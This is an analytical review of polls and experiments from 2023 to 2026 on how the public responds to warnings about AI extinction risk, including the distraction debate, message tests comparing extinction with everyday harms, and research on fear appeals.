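Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations of 342 people who disagreed with the May statement, out of a new sample of 1,101. The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, including one who wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement had left out. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say that other problems should come first (43% compared with 28%).

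Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not dangerous yet. One person recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Another said they couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. About 9% thought people would always control AI, including someone who didn't see why people couldn't just switch the computer off. Most people had presumably never heard Bostrom's paperclip story, which addresses that point.

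Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, which is surprising because advocates had worried so much about sounding like a film plot. The larger objection was to the priority given to AI. Some who disagreed might still have supported action on AI, since they were rejecting its place beside nuclear war rather than the existence of a risk. Pollsters could easily test this by removing the comparison for half the sample. Respondents' explanations are weaker evidence, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion and come up with a reason when asked.

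### The charge of distraction

Several respondents said they worried about AI, but not about extinction. One thought governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger. Critics of the letters went further, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

After the pause letter, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, said they wanted the debate to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that the "end-of-humanity hype" suited technology companies. In June an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

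Experts were making this complaint before ChatGPT was released. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they worried that stories about superintelligence were crowding out more pressing issues. One said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark told wonderful stories, which made their scenarios easy to talk about but didn't show that those scenarios posed the greatest risk. This is the availability heuristic again, used here as a reason to distrust vivid warnings.

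*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* warns that when wealthy countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they may overlook people in poorer countries already suffering from AI-related harms, such as the misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

There are two main replies. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answers the Nature editorial with a principle of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to examine the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no downsides. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) instead questions the critics' causal claims. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which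 then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to present harms. Companies have their own reasons to care about those harms, because scandals damage their brands.

### Testing the charge on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

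The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

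The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without that correction, a few results would probably have looked significant by chance.

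The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the third, the increases in these ratings were smaller and could have been due to chance. Ratings of how likely the harms were rose by 0.36 points out of ten in the second experiment and 0.07 in the third, but neither increase was significant after correction.

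One result, from the second experiment, did suggest distraction. People who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger and had everyone rate every statement, the ratings rose by 0.11 points. The uncertainty range was from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A slight distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the second experiment is unlikely.

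In the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They expected both to have about the same impact if they happened, which is odd, since human extinction would presumably be worse than biased software. Perhaps people found extinction too remote to rate literally.

This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because people answered immediately after reading. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the effects could come from reading about AI at all, rather than about extinction in particular.

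The larger gap is that Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, while many critics were worried about institutions. A survey respondent can give every risk a high rating, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, a newspaper has a limited number of reporters, and a foundation that funds research on one risk has less money for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in funding or regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

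The evidence about institutions is thin and mixed. The cuts to trust and safety work that Lazar and Nelson noted fit the charge, although companies may have made them to save money. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. At least some legislators had therefore heard the objection and agreed with it. A better test would count hearings, budgets and news stories about present harms before and after the 2023 letters, and compare them with the same measures for similar issues unrelated to AI.

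### The fade in 2024

Concern fell after spring 2023. In November, YouGov (2023) repeated its question about the end of the human race, and 43% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, down from 46% in April. The share was 39% in a March 2024 poll of 1,073 adults by YouGov (2024), and 36% when YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024. The total fall of ten points was too large to be chance, although each drop between polls was small enough to be. Few people made the risk a priority. When the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans in spring 2024 what would bring about the end of the United States, 33% named economic collapse and 2% named killer robots, according to Fortune (2024).

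These polls measure concern, so they are only indirect evidence of how much attention people paid. But the decline fits the usual course of a burst of news. The letters were warnings, and no visible disaster followed to confirm them. Companies kept releasing new models, and a presidential election took over American news.

Familiarity is another possible explanation, since more Americans were using AI tools by the end of 2024. Using AI may have reassured some people, but the polls don't show this. In April 2023, 63% of people who used these tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. Frequent users may be younger, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned in 2023. In December 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were still more concerned than average.

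Fear of extinction also seems to have fallen along with a more general unease about AI. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who said AI was already having a negative effect on society fell from 35% in June 2023 to 28% in December 2024. The share who expected its future effect to be negative fell from 42% in March 2024 to 34% that December. The 35% and 42% figures don't show a rise between June 2023 and March 2024, because they come from different questions.

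Concern about extinction and about AI's broader effect on society then rose together. In March 2025, YouGov found 37% of respondents concerned about extinction, and by June the figure was back at 43% (YouGov, 2025). From December to June, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%. Rethink Priorities had found a related pattern in 2023, when people's daily worry about AI was more closely tied to expecting net harm from it than to expecting it to cause extinction.

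## Experiments on arguments and fear, 2023 to 2025

The polls of 2023 and 2024 tracked concern about AI as it rose and fell, but they couldn't show whether any particular article, video or argument had changed anyone's mind. A few people tried to find out by showing members of the public arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe and recording what they thought. Most of these projects were small, and their results appeared on the founding community's own forums.

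### News items about extinction

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that aims to inform the public about threats to human survival. Georgiadis recruited them through Prolific in ten groups of 50 and showed them news articles or videos about AI and extinction. Before and after seeing the material, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

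The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis also counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up. By this measure, 40% of participants became more aware on average, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos worked better than articles.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Only about 7% of participants had listed AI beforehand. Someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity may write "AI" when asked the same question again because it is fresh in their mind or because the purpose of the survey is now obvious. Perhaps more surprisingly, 60% of participants showed no increase. The sample was also unusual. One reader of the summary pointed out that Prolific's American users are well educated and lean heavily Democratic.

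Readers also disagreed about why a CNN clip had done so well. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation, and another thought that a different speaker, James Barrat, was good on camera. The design couldn't separate these explanations, because each item combined an argument with a messenger.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Its *AI X-risk in the News* reports that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine. Awareness increased in 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist, but in only about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News.

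The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, compared with about 58% for Fox News. The explanation is plausible, but the outlets' stories and speakers also differed. With 50 people in each group, chance could also produce a gap of up to about 19 points, and the 22-point gap here is between the best and worst of seven items, where chance gaps tend to be larger. The Fox News video did about as well as The Economist on the estimated chance of extinction.

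### One argument at a time

A news report mixes facts, quotations and pictures, so its effect can't be traced to any one argument. In 2024 Katja Grace, who had earlier questioned her colleagues' reluctance to slow AI down, worked with Nathan Young to test arguments one at a time. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. People estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, and then estimated it again.

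AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the wording of the arguments. One argument is roughly that people will build very capable AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, so AI will end up controlling the future. An eleventh text, used as a control, had the same introduction about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

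In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The genuine arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, from around 24%. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would still occur about 7% of the time.

Two of the ten genuine arguments raised estimates less than the paragraph about music did. People also rated the music paragraph the third most compelling. A reader on LessWrong sensibly suggested that it was a good argument about music, and people may have been rating that. Other answers are harder to explain. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

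The way people entered their answers strongly affected their estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons showing ranges started with much lower estimates, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made small numbers seem normal. These differences had nothing to do with AI, and they are a reason to distrust any finding that depends on a difference of one or two percentage points.

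Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing powerful tools, raised estimates most. An appeal to expert opinion, which AI risk campaigners favour, did worst. Readers learned from it, for example, that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and many had started with a higher estimate, so they may have taken the experts' figure as a correction. Advocates who quote a survey of researchers to alarm people could therefore reassure some of them.

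### How the question changes the answer

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a far more impressive figure from a smaller study, a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and the rest from Prolific. Each person read one of four short explainers, which presented experts' warnings, the problem of AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy about an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story in which people gradually lose control. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% more supportive of federal regulation.

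Wilson concluded that concern about AI is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence. But the study had no control group and didn't measure how concerned participants were before they read anything. They reported once, afterwards, whether the reading had changed them. The story about losing control scored highest, but each text had 25 readers, so the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance.

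The same change in opinion can produce very different headlines. In an invented example, 100 people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, read an article, and estimate it again. Fifty raise their estimate by 4 percentage points, thirty don't change it, and twenty lower it by 5. The increases total 200 points and the decreases 100, so the average across all 100 people rises by 1 point. A campaigner could truthfully say that half the readers became more concerned, and a sceptic that the average estimate rose by 1 point.

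The campaigner also credits the article with every rise. Suppose another 100 people answer twice without reading anything, and 30 give a higher answer the second time and 30 give a lower one because they have forgotten their first answer. The article then probably accounts for only about 20 of the 50 rises.

Suppose the original 100 readers answer only one question, at the end, about whether the article made them more concerned. The fifty who raised their estimates say yes, and some of the others probably do too. They may not remember how worried they were a few minutes ago, may want to be helpful, or may tick "slightly more concerned" to show that they agree with the article. If thirty of them do this, the headline figure becomes 80%, although the article has had the same effect.

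Wilson's answer options made this more likely. People could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so if everyone had answered at random, 60% would have counted as more concerned. Wilson scored the options from −1 to 3. Random answers would have averaged 1.0, and the actual average was 1.5.

The Observatory's follow-up has real figures like those in the example. Among people who saw the item from The Economist, awareness increased in 52%, while average concern rose by 1.5 points out of 10. The Observatory's method also ignores anyone whose answer decreases. Applied to the AI Impacts poll, it would give "20% more aware" and leave out the 15% who lowered their estimates.

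Differences in reporting don't explain everything. Georgiadis and AI Impacts both asked for a probability before and after, and the average rose by 6.8 points in Georgiadis's study but only 1.3 in AI Impacts's. A complete news report probably persuades people more than a few lines of argument. Georgiadis's participants had also hardly thought of AI as a cause of extinction, whereas by 2024 most people had seen headlines about it for a year or more. Neither figure is a comparison with a control group. In Hoes and Gilardi's larger experiments, which did have a control group, reading about extinction also made catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible.

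### A fearful article and a hopeful one

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran the best-designed of the smaller studies, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One version covered only the dangers, a hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

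The fearful article raised people's ratings of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% gave extinction risk the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

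All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless said that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Both the fearful and the hopeful articles slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks or talk to someone about them.

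Johanna acknowledges the study's faults, including too many tests without clear predictions. The study also used only one article of each kind, so if the fearful one happened to have better examples or a weaker ending, the results would reflect that as well as the emotion. Participants answered straight after reading, so it is not known whether those who meant to find out more ever did.

### What research on fear would predict

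Psychologists have studied "fear appeals" since the 1950s. These messages describe a danger to persuade people to act on it, for example by giving up smoking or getting vaccinated. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction (*d* = 0.29), so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

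Fear appeals worked better when they included an "efficacy statement", a claim that the recommended action works or that people can take it. The effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended a one-time action.

Telling people that the recommended action works seems to matter more than telling them they can do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of message in a later analysis of 158 comparisons, many of them from the same experiments. Messages that said the action worked had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it did. Reassuring people about their own ability made no difference.

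Some researchers are more sceptical. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy message and then measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six experiments are not many, but this was a stricter test than comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Few studies measure behaviour at all. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that did. In that study, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

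These averages probably overstate what to expect from warnings about AI. Most of the experiments were about health, and many participants were students. In samples of the general population, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of only 0.14. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06 for environmental topics, which are closer to AI because no one can remove the danger alone. A smoker can quit, but someone frightened of AI can at most vote, write to a politician or join a group, and hope that enough others do the same.

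A warning about human extinction is also about as frightening as a message can be, but the added fear may not make it more effective. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Messages that mentioned death had no clear advantage over messages that didn't. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that people avoid thinking about extinction because it reminds them of their own death. The general research offers little support for this idea, since messages about death still had a positive effect on average.

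The AI studies are compatible with the finding about efficacy, but they don't confirm it. In Johanna's experiment, people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and this partly accounted for the hopeful article's results. But Johanna did not assign that belief at random, so people who already liked regulation may have been more inclined to think it would work. The hopeful and fearful articles also differed in more than what they said about solutions. Georgiadis, AI Impacts and Wilson did not vary efficacy.

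In a proper test, everyone would read the same frightening article, and half would also read a paragraph explaining why a particular law would reduce the danger. The test should then count how many people take some action, such as writing to a legislator. Climate researchers have come closer to this, and their most effective message described campaigns that had worked. Writing a similar message about AI would be harder, because there are fewer successes to describe and experts disagree about which policies would help.

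### When someone argues back

Nearly all these studies showed people only one side of the case, although in public somebody usually argues back. AI Impacts discovered by accident how much counterarguments can matter, because its first poll listed them under each argument. For instance, the argument about capable AI systems with their own goals came with the objection that it is unclear whether those goals would tend to be bad. Of the 40 people in that poll, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates went up overall.

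The difference is too large to dismiss, even with 40 people, but it comes from comparing separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups. The counterarguments also came last. One reader suggested adding a reply to each of them, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again.

The audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 did hear replies. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, suggesting among other things that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average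 estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad, if AI companies continued largely unimpeded, rose by about 6 percentage points. Estimates rose for a third of these respondents and fell for 7%.

Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten people who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts were less convinced, but the pattern fits Georgiadis's finding of a larger effect among people who had barely heard of the risk. If this pattern holds generally, each round of publicity should persuade fewer people than the last.

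The event is weak evidence about the wider public. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. The study had no control group, the comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Still, the result suggests that objections needn't undo an argument's effect when a prepared speaker can answer them on the spot. An advocate rarely has that chance when an opponent replies in a separate article or advertisement.

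### How long it lasts

None of these researchers followed up with their participants. Georgiadis's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. That may be optimistic, since in the panel experiment on American adults, party cues lost about half their influence in only three days.

Better evidence comes from experiments on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes written conversations in which either an AI system or a skilled human tried to change someone's attitude. Immediately afterwards, the AI system had moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points and the humans by 7.3. The researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI system's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If Georgiadis's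 6.8-point effect faded by the same proportions, about 0.4 to 1 point would remain.

Research on fear appeals is more encouraging on this point. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that effects were smaller when researchers measured them more than two weeks later. But only 27 samples had such a long delay, and they came from different experiments than the immediate results did, so they can't show how quickly any one message fades. Asking the same people again would not have cost much. At the rate Wilson paid on Prolific, about $126 for 80 participants, a second survey of all 500 of Georgiadis's participants would have cost less than $800.

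## Extinction or everyday harms: the message tests of 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, most experiments tested whether a message about AI and extinction worked at all. From autumn 2025, campaigners compared such messages with others about jobs, children or the environment, and the extinction messages came last. Some campaigners concluded that anyone who wants public pressure over AI should lead with something else.

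### The advice to change the subject

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors, makes the fullest case for starting with everyday harms. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. He and his co-authors take the risk of catastrophe seriously and want laws to reduce it. They argue that politicians respond to issues voters rank highly and leave the rest to lobbyists and officials. AI ranks low, and three years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't changed that. They conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people already care about, then use the resulting public pressure to push for laws that would also make a catastrophe less likely.

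The claim that the warnings failed is based on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and the Bletchley Park summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been confiding in a chatbot. But people search for what is in the news, and a death is more newsworthy than a warning. Because the searches compare an event with an argument, they can't show that an argument about children would have done better than one about extinction.

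Others had given similar advice. AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* calls for presenting AI as something that affects "people's material lives". Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that the news had moved on after Geoffrey Hinton's warning, and that the movement needed people who could explain the threats "in human terms". A technology entrepreneur new to the field titled an essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

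### Three explanations from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues think people resist a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people anxious, and that people cope by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message. On this view, those who already work on AI risk are unusual because they can think about it and keep functioning.

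The research on fear appeals gives this explanation little support, and some of the paper's own evidence also fits it poorly. Teenage suicide is about death too, yet Trippenbach and colleagues found the public most ready to engage with that subject. In their message test, weapons of mass destruction did better than extinction. A defender of the theory could answer that a stranger's suicide doesn't remind most readers of their own death, but that answer is less convincing for nuclear and biological weapons.

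Another explanation is that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who expects the first year's increase to repeat would predict that it is only 11 times as large. Psychologists have found this mistake even among highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think this mistake makes stories of AI systems rapidly improving themselves feel unrealistic.

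The mistake is real, but its connection to AI messages is a guess. If the mistake made people dismiss AI catastrophe, the public should give catastrophe a lower probability than experts do. But in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, the median American gave a higher figure than the median machine learning researcher had in the survey Grace cites. The questions weren't identical, but the results give no sign that the public was more dismissive. The mistake also can't easily explain why messages about jobs did better, because a forecast of mass unemployment depends on rapid progress too.

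The best supported explanation is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine losing a child than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced. In the study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about a person poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so writers can apparently make even a future disaster compelling by describing an identifiable victim. Personal experience can also make people reject a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the claim "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in focus groups because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber.

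Still, people can worry about AI without feeling personally threatened. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. In it, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent were more worried for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves.

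Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about AI. Their advice could be right even if all three are wrong, since it depends mainly on which messages work.

### What people in five countries worried about

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), presented the results as evidence that people expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways, such as by weakening relationships and making it harder for their children to find work.

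People gave AI a low priority, ranking it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asked about its possible effects, 60% were concerned about human relationships and 57% about jobs, though a change of wording could reverse that three-point gap. Among parents, 52% worried about their child befriending an AI and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Existential risk came last among the possible concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

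Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's harms. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people see AI as one of several forces making life less secure, and that those who already feel the system is failing them resent AI most. This could explain why AI can rank low as a problem even though it worries so many people, because they may count their worry as "unemployment" or "mental health".

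The foundation also looked for people who might act. It asked everyone to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements, combined the answers that tended to go together, and used a clustering program to sort people into twenty groups. It then picked five groups that were unusually inclined to take part in civic life and either worried about AI or expected it to affect their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly and fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, fairly affluent and socially progressive, and worry about both the climate and AI.

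These people may well be the easiest to recruit, since many already vote, protest or sign petitions. But recruiting them would spread concern mostly among people who are already politically active. Recruiting many progressives who also care about the climate could even help make AI risk look like a left-wing cause, which is how climate action lost the support of many Republicans.

### Did fear of losing control halve?

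Two accounts of the Seismic survey seem to contradict each other. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says it found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, along with another poll, as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%.

The survey took place once, in June 2025, so it couldn't have measured a two-year fall by itself. The 67% almost certainly comes from an earlier poll. The essay doesn't quote the question behind either figure or specify whether the earlier poll covered the same countries, so readers can't tell whether the fall reflects a change in opinion or a difference between the polls.

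Different questions could easily produce such a gap. In spring 2023, many more Americans agreed that AI could threaten humanity than told YouGov they were concerned that it would end the human race. "Loss of control" is especially ambiguous, because it can mean an AI system escaping its makers or people handing it more and more decisions. Travis M. listed superintelligence and ceding control to AI as separate concerns for this sort of reason. The format also matters, because people who are allowed to tick only a few worries on a list will leave out some they would have called worrying if asked about each one.

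YouGov's repeated question about the end of the human race gives a fairer comparison. Concern was three points lower in June 2025 than in April 2023, despite a dip in between. YouGov polled only Americans, and the question isn't quite about loss of control, but if that fear had halved, the poll should probably have picked up some of the fall. If Trippenbach's foundation had found a collapse, he would also have had a reason to report it, because it would have strengthened his argument that extinction warnings fail.

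So the fall from 67% to 36% shouldn't be treated as a trend. "Steady at around 60%" is a safer rough description, though it also summarises polls with different questions.

### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans from opt-in online panels to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

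Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message three or four times on average. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Because people can't give every message a high mark, it reveals preferences that an ordinary rating might hide.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

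These results rank the messages against each other, but they don't show how many more people would act after reading about jobs than after reading about extinction. A message scores zero when people pick it as best about as often as they pick it as worst. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

Suppose four messages would lead 30, 29, 28 and 27 of every 100 readers to sign a petition. Those differences would hardly matter to a campaign. But if most readers notice that the fourth message is slightly weaker, it will lose nearly every comparison and come last by a wide margin. Readers could also find all four messages compelling without any of them signing.

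People in this test only had to choose between messages, not act on them. The focus groups suggest that this matters for jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The most compelling of the 18 messages can therefore still lead people to retrain instead of getting involved in politics.

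Three messages are also a small sample of what one could write about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left someone doubting what was real, lowered the average for mental health; without it, the theme scored about zero. The three messages about extinction might also have been weak examples, but weak wording is less likely to explain the whole result, because the extinction theme did poorly in almost every group and in a British study with different texts.

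### The British trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read arguments about AI's harms, and the lab measured how willing they were to act. The 11 arguments covered subjects including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction.

In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It reported the results as an index from 0 to 100. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a score of 14 for extinction, the lowest of all. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38.

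The lab's short account of the trial, in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, gives the order of the harms but not the formula for the index. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the results against the strongest argument. If so, the extinction argument's score of 14 means that it had 14% of the environmental argument's effect, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. The size of either effect would still be unknown, because the scores would be 100 and 14 whether the two arguments raised willingness by 50 and 7 points or by 5 and 0.7.

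By the end of the study, at least 867 participants, more than a quarter of the total, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is a more demanding measure than any in the American test. But the figure combines participants who read different arguments, so it can't show that the environmental argument brought in more signatures. It also doesn't measure persuasion, because British support for AI regulation was already high and many of these people would probably have signed without reading anything.

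The gap between two arguments would also have to be large to be convincing. If the lab divided people equally among the 11 arguments, about 315 read each one. With roughly a quarter of each group signing, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points could be due to chance. Environment and extinction may well have differed by more than that, but the arguments in the middle of the table could easily change places if the test were repeated.

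According to the lab, the environmental message won because data centres are tangible. A data centre needs planning permission, a water permit and the approval of elected officials, so opponents have something to do and a fair chance of winning. That fits the finding that fear appeals work better when people believe the recommended action will help. But readers in an online study may not have had a planning dispute in mind. ADM+S's *Australians aware of AI's environmental costs*, from an Australian research centre, reports that participants mostly saw AI's use of electricity and water as "distant and abstract", and many had never thought about the buildings behind it. If British readers were similar, tangibility can't be the whole explanation. Environmental harm may have done well partly because Britain has had a large environmental movement for decades, so people already knew what an environmental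 petition was for.

Anger was the emotion most closely associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab could randomly assign arguments but not emotions, and people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry. Anger also seems to help with some actions more than others. In research reported in PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, outrage helped petitions spread further on social media but didn't bring them more signatures.

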